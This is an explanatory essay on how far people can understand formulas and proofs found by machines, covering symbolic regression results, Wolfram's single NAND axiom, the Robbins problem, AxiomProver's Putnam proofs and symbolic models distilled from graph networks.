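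Node counts remain standard despite these criticisms. *GESR* (2026), which introduces a new search method, uses them to measure how interpretable its formulas are. The 2022 competition also asked an infectious disease specialist to rate formulas that predicted COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York state. The specialist scored each formula from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this model". The winning program returned a nearly linear formula with one interaction between variables. But the specialist also saw each formula's accuracy and simplicity score, and someone can trust a formula without being able to explain it.

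Programs often return formulas much longer than the rule behind the data. In *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024), two leading methods fitted physics equations from the Feynman set with formulas whose median lengths were 50 and 100 nodes. The longest equation in that set has about 40. A person who struggles to understand a 100-node formula may do so because the program compressed the data poorly, and might understand a shorter formula easily.

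### Formulas that people could explain

*Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009) brought symbolic regression to wide attention. Schmidt and Lipson's program took measurements of moving systems, such as a mass on a spring and a double pendulum, and looked for quantities that stay constant. Useless ones are easy to find, since sin²x + cos²x is constant for any data. The program therefore also tested whether each candidate correctly predicted how one measured quantity changes relative to another.

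For a mass on a spring, in suitable units, the energy is proportional to x² + v², where x is the position and v the velocity. If x² + v² stays constant, then v must change by −x/v times any small change in x. The program could compare that ratio with the measurements. The formula passes this test, but so does its square, or any other non-constant smooth function of it. The program favoured short formulas, and physicists recognised the formulas that remained as energies and other standard quantities of mechanics.

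People could already read, use and explain these formulas before the program found them. *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2012) disputes the claim that the program's test contained no assumptions about physical laws. Either way, people chose which quantities to measure and already had names for the results. The experiment is good evidence that a search can find such formulas, but weak evidence that people would understand a formula for which they had no theory.

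A result from chemistry was new. Perovskites are crystals made of two metals, usually called A and B, and oxygen, and some of them speed up the release of oxygen when electricity splits water. In 2020 Baicheng Weng and colleagues used symbolic regression to find a formula that predicts how well they do this. As Aldeia notes, the search minimised both size and error and needed only a small data set. The result was μ/t, where

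μ = r_B / r_O and t = (r_A + r_O) / (√2 (r_B + r_O))

and the r's are the radii of the three kinds of ion. A lower value means a more active catalyst. Weng and colleagues then made five new perovskites, and four of them were among the most active known.

Chemists could use this formula immediately. Substituting the radii gives

μ/t = √2 r_B (r_B + r_O) / (r_O (r_A + r_O))

so a larger A ion or a smaller B ion should help. Geometry explains how the ratio depends on the ions, but it takes further chemistry to explain why ions of these sizes release oxygen faster. The formula has three nodes only because chemists already had names for μ and t, the second of which dates from the 1920s. Written in terms of radii, it has 13. The search inherited a useful vocabulary, and its readers did too.

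Arthur Grundner and colleagues found a much longer formula that people can still largely explain. A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes too large to show individual clouds, so it needs a rule for how much of each box clouds cover. They searched for one using data from a finer simulation. Their best formula fits about as well as neural networks, accounting for 94 percent of the variation. It has 11 adjustable constants and five variables, so it needs at least 31 nodes, well above Aldeia's 10 or 20.

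The formula is a sum of three parts, which makes it easier to explain. The first depends on humidity and temperature. The second depends on how humidity changes with height, which matters for the low sheets of cloud that form under dry air over the ocean. The third depends on the water and ice already in the box and pushes the formula's output towards zero when the box contains neither. A meteorologist can examine each part separately, much as Kacprzyk and van der Schaar recommend. The researchers had also required the formula to respect physical constraints, so they had partly built its intelligibility into the search. Others run the same kind of search on the inner workings of a trained neural network instead of on raw data.

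### The Ramanujan Machine

In mathematics, a search can check a formula against a constant to as many digits as it likes, so noise is no longer a problem. In 2021 a group led by Ido Kaminer described the Ramanujan Machine, a set of programs that look for formulas for constants such as e and π. The programs propose formulas without proving them. One of their early finds was

e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

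The pattern is easy to read, and a reader can use it to calculate e. Stopping at 5 gives 49/18, or about 2.7222, and stopping one step later gives about 2.7188. To four decimal places, e is 2.7183. But the formula gives no hint of why the result should be e.

An explanation appears if one writes the results differently. The value 49/18 equals

1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! + 1/(3 × 3!)

where 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first four terms belong to the standard series for e. Stopping one step later replaces the last term with 1/4! + 1/(4 × 4!), and the same thing happens at every step. The leftover term soon becomes negligible, so the fraction must approach e. Mathematicians can prove the pattern by induction. The new notation is longer, but it connects the formula with something they already understand.

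Proofs like this explain formulas one at a time. In 2025 Tomer Raz and colleagues, from the same group, collected several hundred formulas for π from research papers and found that more than a third come from a single mathematical object, a grid in which each step has a matrix (a table of numbers; such tables can be multiplied together). Multiplying the matrices along any route between two points gives the same product, and travelling across the grid in different directions gives different formulas for π. Some of these go back to Euler and Gauss, and others came from the Ramanujan Machine.

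Someone who has proved two of the formulas separately may still not see why both exist, but the grid provides a reason. Finding that reason required new concepts, and studying the symbols of a single formula, however closely, would probably not have produced them. This is encouraging for those who hope to understand what machines find, but mathematicians had a lot of existing theory to work with, and many of the programs' other formulas were still unproved when the group first published them.

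### Different formulas that fit the same data

A short formula can be accurate and still be the wrong one. Aldeia ran 25 methods on 12 data sets from physics and astronomy, most of which have an accepted formula. Only one method recovered an accepted law, the relation between the brightness and the period of certain pulsating stars. For seven of the 12 data sets, the formula closest to the accepted one had a perfect score to two decimal places and at most 29 nodes.

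For Kepler's data on the planets, that formula was

1.98 × tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is a planet's distance from the Sun and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. It has ten nodes, and anyone with a calculator can use it. But because tanh levels off, the formula implies that no orbit can last longer than 2.76 in the units of the data set, however distant the planet. Under Kepler's law the period grows without limit. A scientist who tried to explain why planets obey a tanh would be looking for a reason that doesn't exist.

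In the competition, de Franca and colleagues tested this kind of failure directly. They generated data from a curve with a small ripple, let the programs see inputs from −15 to 15, and tested them on inputs from 15 to 40. Many of the formulas did worse there than a constant guess would have done. In a separate task, the programs had to recover the exact formula behind the data, and they managed this only at the two easiest of four levels. One of them wrote

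0.4 × (x₁ + 6.25) × (x₂ − 3.75) + 10.37

for a rule that the organisers had written as 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1. The two agree except for rounding. The program's version is shorter, and it makes clear that x₂ has no effect when x₁ is −6.25, which is hard to see in the original. Even after a search has found the right rule, people may therefore have to choose the version that answers their question.

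These failures might only mean that the searches weren't thorough. Harry Desmond, Deaglan Bartlett and Pedro Ferreira removed that doubt in 2023 with exhaustive symbolic regression, which tries every formula up to a certain size built from a chosen set of operators. They applied it to the rotation of galaxies. Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies move faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Some astronomers attribute this to unseen matter, while others propose that gravity follows a different law at very low accelerations. The observed acceleration is closely related to the acceleration that visible matter should cause, and those who propose a different law regard this relation as a sign of it.

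Desmond and colleagues ranked the formulas with a two-part code, preferring those that gave the shortest total description. The best formulas did not clearly show the behaviour at low accelerations that the proposed law requires. They then generated artificial data from the proposed law and found that the search was unlikely to recover it. They concluded that the measurements cover too narrow a range and are too uncertain to settle the form of the relation. Studying any of the leading formulas more closely would not have helped, because the data lacked the necessary information.

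### Why known laws are a biased sample

The accepted formulas in Aldeia's test mostly have fewer than 20 nodes, and he asks whether programs should concentrate on formulas of that size. The known laws of nature are usually short and people understand them, but this doesn't show that the next short formula will be intelligible too, because the known laws are the ones people managed to find. People searched by hand, so they could test only a few forms, and they did best with systems such as planets and gases, where a few quantities account for most of what happens. They also invented concepts such as energy that made the laws shorter. Any rule too long or too strange to occur to anyone is still unknown, and nobody knows how many such rules there are.

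Some short formulas became famous when people could read and use them but not yet explain them. Kepler published his law relating the planets' periods to their distances in 1619, and Newton derived it from gravity in 1687. Johann Balmer found a formula for the colours of light that hydrogen emits in 1885, and Niels Bohr gave the first successful explanation in 1913. Each explanation depended on a theory about something the formula didn't mention, gravity for Kepler's law and the structure of the atom for Balmer's formula.

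The Titius–Bode rule still has no accepted explanation. In the 18th century astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun roughly follow 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, where the Earth's distance is 1. The rule fitted Uranus, discovered in 1781, and later the dwarf planet Ceres, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 when the true distance is about 30. The pattern may be partly a coincidence, in which case there is little to understand. It is therefore worth checking whether an unexplained short formula holds for new cases before concluding that it is beyond human understanding.

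### Search guided by language models

Newer systems use neural networks to suggest formulas, instead of relying only on random changes. In 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues published LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems designed so that a language model can't succeed just by reciting a well-known equation. Some problems rearrange familiar laws into unusual forms, and others add unfamiliar terms. The best system they tested found the right form in 31.5 percent of cases. Li and colleagues argued in 2026 that language models still mostly try one formula after another and need many attempts. But they were promoting a different method, and newer language models may do better.

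Other systems use smaller networks trained specifically on formulas. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) examines one of these and finds that its correct formulas average 5.7 elements and its incorrect ones 11.2. Longer targets are harder, but the network also tends to produce formulas that are too long when it fails to find the correct one. It has particular trouble with logarithms, which appear 56 times in the 6,125 formulas it recovered and 1,676 times in the 3,125 it didn't. A scientist who saw only the recovered formulas might conclude that logarithms hardly matter in the subject.

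In *MOSAIC-SR* (2026), a network drafts an outline that a second search refines. The true equations had six operators or fewer in 170 of 200 runs, but the first outline had at least 13 in 118 of them. Runs with short outlines reached the accuracy threshold in about ten seconds, while those with the longest typically hadn't reached it by the end. The length of the true equation predicted the search's speed less reliably than the length of the outline did, so node count is an imperfect measure of difficulty for machines too.

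Guidance from a trained network could make formulas easier to understand. A language model has learned from human writing, so it will tend to suggest forms that scientists already use, which are easier to interpret than a random expression tree. But Aldeia warns that pre-trained models may repeat established patterns and fail to explore new ones, whereas random changes can lead anywhere. The search would then have the same bias as the known laws. If such a system keeps returning formulas that scientists find natural, that may reflect its training more than the subject, and it may never find formulas that would be hard to understand.

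## Proofs found by machines

A formula that fits every measurement so far may still be a coincidence, but a theorem is true once a reliable program has checked every step of its proof. Anyone who asks why the theorem is true is therefore asking about a real fact. Wolfram's *Science Technology QA for Kids and others* (2026) distinguishes knowing that a result is true from learning why, both of which mathematicians want from a proof.

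A short theorem can have an enormously long proof. Any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue contains three numbers of the same colour that satisfy a² + b² = c². A computer search established this in 2016, and its record took up about 200 terabytes, as Yu and Jia recount in *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025).

Somebody may find a shorter proof of that theorem. But in any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, no computable rule can give an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof based on the theorem's length. With such a rule, a program could decide whether any statement has a proof by trying every proof up to the limit, and logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for every statement. So short theorems can have very long proofs, and even a short proof may explain almost nothing.

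### A proof that consists of one fraction

In 1990 Herbert Wilf and Doron Zeilberger published a method for proving formulas for sums. Nearly the whole proof is a single fraction, called a certificate, which a program can find. One of the simplest sums it can handle is

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,n) = 2ⁿ

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The certificate is

R(n,k) = −k / (2(n − k + 1))

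To use it, divide each term of the sum by 2ⁿ and call the result F(n,k). The claim is now that the F's add up to 1. Multiply F(n,k) by the certificate and call the result G(n,k). The proof rests on one equation:

F(n+1,k) − F(n,k) = G(n,k+1) − G(n,k)

The table checks it for n = 2, with every value in eighths.

| k | F(2,k) | F(3,k) | F(3,k) − F(2,k) | G(2,k) | G(2,k+1) − G(2,k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
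| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In general, G(n,k) simplifies to −C(n,k−1)/2ⁿ⁺¹. This form also gives the value at k = n + 1, where the certificate would divide by zero. Substituting it into the equation and multiplying by 2ⁿ⁺¹ leaves C(n+1,k) = C(n,k) + C(n,k−1), the familiar rule for building Pascal's triangle. When the equation is summed over all k, the G's cancel except for the first and last, which are zero. The sum of the F's is therefore the same for n + 1 as for n. Since it is 1 when n is 0, it is 1 for every n.

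A student can check all this in a few minutes without learning why the answer is a power of two. The usual proof explains why in two sentences. C(n,k) is the number of subsets of n things that have k members, so the sum counts every subset. Picking a subset means deciding whether to include each of the n things, so there are 2^n subsets.

The counting proof also suggests other results. If each of the n things can be left out, painted red or painted blue, the same argument shows that C(n,0) + 2C(n,1) + 4C(n,2) + … equals 3ⁿ. The certificate doesn't help with this sum, which needs its own.

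Even so, the certificate contains an intelligible idea, though the form that suits the program conceals it. Pascal's rule means that every number in one row of the triangle contributes to two numbers in the next, so each row's total is double the previous row's. A reader who does the cancelling by hand could notice this.

### An axiom with six NANDs

Wolfram's axiom for logic, which he found by blind search, is

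((a·b)·c)·(a·((a·c)·a)) = c

where the dot means NAND. It is easy to see why the equation is true. Restated with "and", "or" and "not", the left side means "c, but not both a and b; or else both a and c". When c is false, both parts are false. When c is true, the first part can fail only if a and b are both true, and then the second part holds. So the left side is true exactly when c is.

Surprisingly, any operation that satisfies this equation for all a, b and c must also satisfy every other equation that is true of NAND, including a·b = b·a. These equations are the laws of Boolean algebra. A proof of this only has to derive three axioms that Henry Sheffer published in 1913, because mathematicians already knew that all the other laws follow from those three.

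An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for a formal proof without human guidance, does this by combining equations it already has into new ones, called lemmas. Its simplest step is substitution. Suppose it has

a·a = a·((a·a)·a) and (a·a)·a = a·(a·a)

The second equation allows it to replace the bracket at the end of the first, which gives a·a = a·(a·(a·a)).

The other kind of step, which Wolfram calls bisubstitution, makes an equation more specific so that part of it will match another equation. An example comes from the proof for a sister axiom of the same length:

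(a·((b·a)·a))·(b·(c·a)) = b

The prover also has the lemma a·((a·a)·a) = a·a. Its left side matches part of the axiom when b = a. The axiom then becomes (a·((a·a)·a))·(a·(c·a)) = a, and the lemma shortens this to (a·a)·(a·(c·a)) = a.

Neither kind of step requires knowing what the dot means. The hard part is choosing which lemmas to make. One round of bisubstitution on Wolfram's axiom produces 24 lemmas, and the proof he studied uses four of them. The next round produces 31,431, and the proof uses 13. At its peak, the prover was tracking just over a million candidate lemmas.

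Wolfram reports in *Who Can Understand the Proof?* (2025) that the full proof has 307 steps and that its longest lemma contains 60 symbols. He concentrated on the part that proves a·b = b·a, because much of the work is done once the prover reaches that result. That part takes 104 steps. Replacing every lemma with its own proof, until only the original axiom is left, increases the count to 83,314. About halfway from a·b to b·a, the expanded calculation passes through an expression with more than 63,000 symbols.

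Reusing lemmas therefore makes the proof about 800 times shorter. Naming a|b also shortened the NAND formulas for "differ", though by much less. But people normally remember a lemma because it means something to them. Apart from a·b = b·a, Wolfram didn't recognise any of the lemmas the proof relies on most. He says that in 25 years neither he nor anyone else has made much progress in understanding the proof.

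### Why the attempts to explain it failed

Wolfram first tried better notation. He looked for combinations of NANDs that occur often enough to be worth naming, but naming them barely shortened the proof. He also looked for recurring groups of steps, hoping to treat each as one larger step, but the groups were too varied.

Human proofs usually pass through theorems that readers know, so Wolfram looked for lemmas that could play the same role in machine proofs. He generated proofs of 1,341 short facts about NAND and checked which lemmas they shared. Together the proofs used about 200,000 lemmas, of which only about 1,200 were distinct, and 49 appeared in every proof. Many of those 49 were long expressions that the prover derives at the start by applying the axiom to itself. Taking all 49 for granted cut the proof of a·b = b·a to 51 steps, but they were no easier to follow. In another case,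 adding two well-chosen lemmas cut a proof from 56 steps to nine, but Wolfram still found it remarkably hard to follow.

In January 2025, he also tested language models. When they tried to prove the theorem, they made mistakes such as assuming that (a·b)·c always equals a·(b·c), which is false for NAND. When he gave them the finished proof, they described the problem well in general terms but added little about the details beyond repeating them. Language models have become far better at mathematics since then, so these failures are weak evidence of what a current one could do.

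Wolfram suspects that no explanation exists. He thinks the proof is probably a case of computational irreducibility, and that the theorem "just happens to be true". This is a guess based on his failed attempts, most of which looked for patterns in the output of a single prover. Those attempts are good evidence that the proof contains no obvious pattern of the kinds he looked for, but much weaker evidence about whether somebody could find a different proof, or a theory that makes this one unsurprising.

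Wolfram's own measurements also suggest that the prover's proofs are longer than necessary. For lemmas he knew to be two steps from the axiom, it most often found four-step proofs. He reported in 2018 that an earlier version of the software took 504 steps to derive just the third of Sheffer's axioms. The figure of 307 therefore depends on the program as well as the theorem.

In his 2025 essay, Wolfram challenged readers to understand the proof well enough to follow and reproduce it. Nobody appears to have done so yet. Norm Megill, who created the proof-checking system Metamath, was working on simplifying the proof shortly before he died in December 2021, according to Wolfram in *Notes & Thanks*.

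### A much shorter proof for the sister axiom

*Short Single Axioms for Boolean Algebra* (McCune, Veroff and colleagues, 2002) derives Sheffer's three axioms from the sister axiom in 66 steps, which take up about two pages. McCune and colleagues removed most of the proof's original length by repeatedly blocking some of the equations in their current proof and making the prover, Otter, search again. They suspect that still shorter proofs exist.

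Commutativity, a·b = b·a, appears on the 20th line. By then the prover has two lemmas:

a·((b·a)·a) = b·a and a·((b·a)·a) = a·b

The two lemmas have the same left side, so their right sides must be equal. Anyone can follow this step. But the lemmas follow from 15 other steps, and nothing in those steps suggests that the prover is getting closer to commutativity. A patient person could check all 20 lines in an afternoon and still be no better at predicting which other equations would work as axioms.

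The two axioms differ, so their proofs aren't directly comparable. Still, if length were the main obstacle, this proof should be much easier to understand than Wolfram's, and there is little sign that it is. People have, however, checked the result thoroughly. McCune and colleagues ran their proof through a separate checking program. Łukaszuk and Grabowski (2004) formalised the result in Mizar in *Short Sheffer Stroke-Based Single Axiom for Boolean Algebras*, and the Lean community has a Lean version.

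The Lean version has a landmark of the kind that Wolfram wanted. It first derives two simpler axioms, which Robert Veroff had already proved sufficient:

a·b = b·a and (a·b)·(a·(b·c)) = a

In words, the second one means that a is true exactly when "a and b" is true or "a, but not both b and c" is true. Veroff also showed that Boolean algebra follows from commutativity and any one of the 25 candidates that passed Wolfram's first tests. Much of the mystery is therefore why an equation that looks so lopsided forces the operation to be commutative.

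### The parts that people can explain

Mathematicians have known since 1973 why Boolean algebra must have a single axiom. R. Padmanabhan and R. W. Quackenbush found a general method for combining several axioms into one, and it applies to Boolean algebra. Logic is not unusual in this respect. Burris (2025), in the online discussion *A single axiom for Boolean algebra*, adds that the proportion of operations on a finite set that have a single axiom approaches 100 percent as the set gets larger.

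The 1973 method tends to produce very long axioms, sometimes with tens of millions of symbols. Even with a lot of help from theorem provers, the shortest axiom for NAND that McCune had obtained from it had 105 symbols, while Wolfram's has 15. People can explain why the long axioms work because somebody designed them, whereas Wolfram's came from a search that tested candidates without any design.

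The other half of Wolfram's result, that no shorter axiom will do, is also fairly easy to understand. McCune and colleagues ruled out some forms with simple arguments and used programs to list the rest. Every remaining candidate was a special case of one of eight equations. Another program then found an operation on the numbers 0 to 3 that satisfies all eight but is not commutative:

| First number | Result if the second is 0 or 2 | Result if the second is 1 or 3 |
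|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 | 3 |

Here 0·1 is 2 but 1·0 is 0. None of the eight equations implies that the operation is commutative, so none can be an axiom for logic.

The table looks arbitrary, but it has a simple rule if one writes the four numbers in binary, as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Then x·y is the last digit of y followed by the first digit of x. All eight equations have the form

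(y·x)·(x·w) = x

with different expressions in place of w. The last digit of x·w is the first digit of x, and the first digit of y·x is the last digit of x. Combining them puts x back together, whatever w is. A change of notation, which did nothing for the long proof, explains in three sentences why all eight candidates fail.

### Who found the axiom

Wolfram writes that the list of 25 candidates appeared on his screen on 29 January 2000, and that his computer then proved two of them to be axioms for logic. McCune and colleagues say that he sent them the 25 candidates and asked whether Otter could prove any to be single axioms. They proved the same two, though they wrote one in mirror image. Their technical report on the sister axiom came out in June 2000, and their journal article on both axioms in 2002. Wolfram's proof appeared in his book *A New Kind of Science* the same year.

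Szudzik (2018), in *Boolean Algebra/Simplicity*, withdrew an earlier statement that Veroff, not Wolfram, had proved the axiom. The physicist Bruno Le Floch, in the same discussion as Burris, thought there was a good chance that Wolfram had found both axioms first, although the others published first and described their methods much more clearly.

Wolfram's claim that just two of the 25 candidates work is wrong. In 2003 Thomas Hillenbrand reported that the prover Waldmeister had confirmed two more, according to an update that McCune and colleagues added to their article's web page. A good explanation in response to Wolfram's challenge should therefore probably cover all four axioms and show what the failed candidates lack.

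### The Robbins problem

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether Boolean algebra follows from three equations, in which + means "or" and ′ means "not":

- x + y = y + x
- (x + y) + z = x + (y + z)
- ((x + y)′ + (x′ + y)′)′ = y

The first two are familiar from ordinary addition. The third means that y is true exactly when "x or y" and "not x, or y" are both true. As with Wolfram's axiom, we can easily see that the equations are true, but it is hard to tell whether they are enough. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the twentieth century, worked on the problem without solving it.

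McCune's program EQP solved the Robbins problem in 1996. In *Knuckledragger Solvers for Terence Tao's Equational Reasoning Challenge*, Zucker calls this a famous success of automated proof. Steve Winker had already shown that it was enough to prove that some two elements c and d satisfy c + d = c. People therefore understood the importance of EQP's goal before the program reached it, and the part of the proof that EQP supplied was quite short.

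The computer's version was still unpleasant to read, largely because of its many nested negations. In 1998 Bernd Dahn published a revision meant for human readers. Louis Kauffman worked through the proof in a notation that draws each negation as a box around the expression it applies to. New notation helped in this case, and within a few years mathematicians had versions they could follow by hand.

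Dahn and Kauffman made EQP's proof easier to read, but Wolfram asks for more than that, because he wants to know why his axiom works. Still, comparing the two cases gives some reason to doubt that machine proofs in this area are beyond human understanding. Mathematicians had thought about the Robbins equations for 60 years before EQP solved the problem, while hardly anyone had thought about Wolfram's axiom before his search found it.

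### Twenty-two million small theorems

In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, in which volunteers worked out which of 4,694 short laws about a single operation imply which others. There are about 22 million pairs to settle, and many can be settled with a single counterexample. For instance, commutativity doesn't imply associativity, because averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. Averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, but averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

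Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, found that the prover Vampire could prove all the true implications and refute the vast majority of the false ones. With so many proofs, nobody expects to understand each one, and most of the individual results would not be worth the effort.

Le Floch came across a more interesting case while discussing Wolfram's axiom. He wanted axioms for the operation "x and not y", which for sets means removing from x everything that is also in y. Written with a minus sign, the two laws he found are

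x − (x − y) = y − (y − x)

x − ((y − (x − z)) − z) = x

Both make sense as statements about sets. In the first, each side is the overlap of x and y. In the second, the long bracket is the part of y outside both x and z, so removing it from x changes nothing.

Le Floch outlined a proof that these two laws are enough. He devised the plan himself, but provers had supplied many of the steps. Burris, a retired specialist in the subject, thought the argument looked good but said independent checks would reassure him about any steps that only a prover could reach. He asked how much weight people should give to results obtained only with provers and not proved in Lean, and how much credit their authors should get. Le Floch agreed that such proofs were unconvincing on their own and said he would try to formalise his in Lean.

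Both men worried about whether the result was correct, but understanding it turned out to be easier. Burris wrote to nine experts, and one of them, Keith Kearnes, promptly replied with axioms for every operation on two elements. His list agreed with what Le Floch had found. It also included the mathematical name for these structures, implication algebras, which made it possible to look up what others had proved about them. All this took about a week.

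### AxiomProver at the Putnam competition

The Putnam is an annual mathematics competition for university students, with 12 very difficult problems. In December 2025 the AI system AxiomProver solved all 12, eight of them within the time allowed, and wrote the proofs in Lean. Its developer, Axiom, then had its mathematicians comment on the proofs. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) is promotional, but it is unusually specific about which proofs the mathematicians could follow.

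One problem asks how small 2,025 matrices can be if they are arranged in a ring and each commutes with its two neighbours (gives the same product in either order) but with no others. Axiom's mathematicians had found makeshift solutions for up to ten matrices but no general method. AxiomProver made every matrix a projection onto a line in three-dimensional space, which takes each point to the nearest point on the line. Two such projections onto different lines commute exactly when the lines are perpendicular, so the problem becomes finding a ring of 2,025 lines in which only neighbours are perpendicular. Such a ring exists, so three-by-three matrices are enough. The mathematicians understood the idea as soon as they saw it. Most of the Lean code checks that one particular ring of lines works, which a human author might have left to the reader's intuition.

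The mathematicians found a geometry proof harder to follow. AxiomProver had written it without drawing a diagram, and they couldn't follow the argument until they drew one by hand. They found a third proof, about a grid of whole numbers, harder to like. It works through cases for 1,061 lines, while one of the mathematicians had a solution that fits in a single picture.

The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to whether it is intelligible. On a problem about arranging numbers in order, AxiomProver and the mathematicians both split each arrangement at its largest or smallest member. This idea takes a couple of paragraphs to explain in English, but the Lean proof is 2,054 lines long, nearly twice as long as the tedious proof about the grid. Most of those lines spell out details that a human reader would fill in without noticing.

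These were competition problems, which people design to have reasonably short solutions. The commentators also work for the company that built the system. Proofs of open research problems may well be harder to understand. But this small set includes one proof that taught experts something immediately, one that became clear with a drawing, and one that they liked less than their own proof.

### Whether machine proofs resist summary

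Yu and Jia expect the worst cases to become common. They argue that very long old proofs can usually be broken down into key ideas, while automated systems often produce proofs with no visible structure. They think it plausible that these proofs can hardly be compressed. The evidence from provers is against this. Wolfram's prover often took twice as many steps as it needed, and McCune and colleagues could shorten Otter's first proofs considerably, so such proofs are not close to the shortest possible.

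One of Yu and Jia's examples also shows that counting steps can be misleading. Thomas Hales's proof that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest takes a few hundred printed pages, plus computer calculations. The formal version takes about half a million lines of code and hundreds of millions of elementary steps. Yu and Jia estimate that a person reading a thousand steps an hour would need centuries to finish it. Mathematicians can instead read the few hundred pages and leave the elementary steps to the computer.

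As a remedy, Yu and Jia propose giving every proof summaries fitted to different readers' time and computing power. They admit that nobody has a standard way to measure how much meaning a summary loses, and that some proofs may have no summary that is both short enough and faithful enough.

Reading time will limit mathematicians in practice long before anyone reaches such a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, many of them with Lean proofs. A mathematician who studied one a week would need almost 14 years to finish. Where a Lean proof exists, people can rely on the result and decide later whether to study it. OpenAI said that the results without one could contain errors, so somebody has to follow those arguments to find out whether they are right.

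## Accurate scientific models and the variables they use

People rarely have a proof that a scientific model is correct, and trust it because its predictions match measurements. They can trust a neural network for the same reason, even if nobody knows how it arrives at its answers. The network may be a needlessly complicated version of a short rule that uses variables scientists already know, such as mass and force. It may instead rely on a few variables that nobody has named, or on thousands of separate regularities that no short rule sums up. Researchers can't tell which from accurate predictions alone, so they have to look inside the model or test it on something new.

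### Finding forces inside a network

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, looked for familiar terms in networks trained on systems whose laws they already knew. They simulated four or eight particles that push or pull on one another through springs, electric charge or forces like gravity. They then trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration, which it does in three steps:

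1. For every pair of particles, a small neural network takes their masses, charges and positions and produces a list of numbers, called a message.
2. The program adds up all the messages sent to the same particle.
3. Another small network takes this total and the particle's own properties, and outputs the acceleration.

The layout resembles Newtonian mechanics, where a body's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. But training does not require the messages to be forces, and a message of 100 numbers can encode the same information in countless ways.

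Cranmer and colleagues therefore tried to keep the messages small. In one version they allowed only two numbers per message for particles in a plane and three for particles in space. In another they kept all 100 numbers but added a penalty proportional to their size to the training score, so that any number that didn't improve the predictions enough shrank towards zero. A third version added random noise to the numbers and penalised those that carried information. To test whether the messages represented forces, the researchers measured how well a weighted sum of the true force components could reproduce the most important numbers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

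| Messages | Prediction error, springs in a plane | Match with true forces, springs in a plane | Force laws recovered, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no limit | 0.047 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 numbers | 0.046 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on size | 0.045 | 1.00 | 6 |
| 100 numbers, blurred with noise | 1.7 | 0.88 | 4 |

On the springs, the unrestricted network was about as accurate as the two best restricted ones, yet its messages had almost nothing to do with forces. Accuracy therefore did not require messages that were hard to interpret. However, the size penalty failed for electric charges, where the match with the true forces was below 0.01.

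A short piece of algebra explains why small messages should turn into forces. Let φ be the network in step 3, and ignore mass. If the predictions are perfect for a particle with one neighbour, φ turns that neighbour's message into its force. With two neighbours the forces add up, and so do the messages, which means that

φ(m₁ + m₂) = φ(m₁) + φ(m₂)

A well-behaved function with this property is linear. If a message also has only as many numbers as the force has components, it must be the force with its components scaled and mixed together.

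Cranmer and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the messages. For springs in a plane it gave

1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical separations of two particles and r is the distance between them. Apart from small errors in the constants, this equals

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy) × (1 − 1/r)

which is the force of a spring of natural length 1, measured along a line about 66 degrees from the horizontal. Someone who expected separate horizontal and vertical forces might not recognise it immediately, but the translation takes one line.

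The network also made the search possible. When Cranmer and colleagues ran symbolic regression directly on the raw data for six particles, the formulas were meaningless and fitted poorly. They give the example of a rule with two parts, each with a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both parts together means considering 10¹⁸ combinations, but a trained network that keeps the parts separate reduces this to two searches of a billion formulas each.

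### A formula for dark matter

The same method also produced a formula that nobody had written before. In simulations of the universe, dark matter gathers into clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues trained a graph network on 215,854 of them to predict how much denser than average the matter around each halo is. Of the 100 numbers in a message, only one varied noticeably, so a single number held everything the network used about a neighbouring halo. Symbolic regression then gave

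excess density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = the sum, over the other halos, of (C₄ + m) / (C₅ + (C₆r)^C₇)

where M is the halo's own mass, m and r are the mass and distance of another halo, and the C's are constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand, which adds up the mass of all halos within a fixed distance.

The sum is simpler than it looks, because the fitted value of C₇ is 20.3, and such a high power works almost like a cut-off. A halo 10 percent nearer than a certain distance gets 89 percent of its full weight, while one 10 percent further away gets 13 percent. The sum is therefore nearly equivalent to the hand-designed formula, with a slightly less sharp cut-off.

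The rest of the formula is harder to explain. If two halos have the same neighbours, the new formula gives the heavier one a lower density, while the hand-designed formula gives it a higher one. Cranmer and colleagues thought their formula made physical sense overall, but they left the less obvious differences for a later study. People can read and use the formula, but they can only partly explain it.

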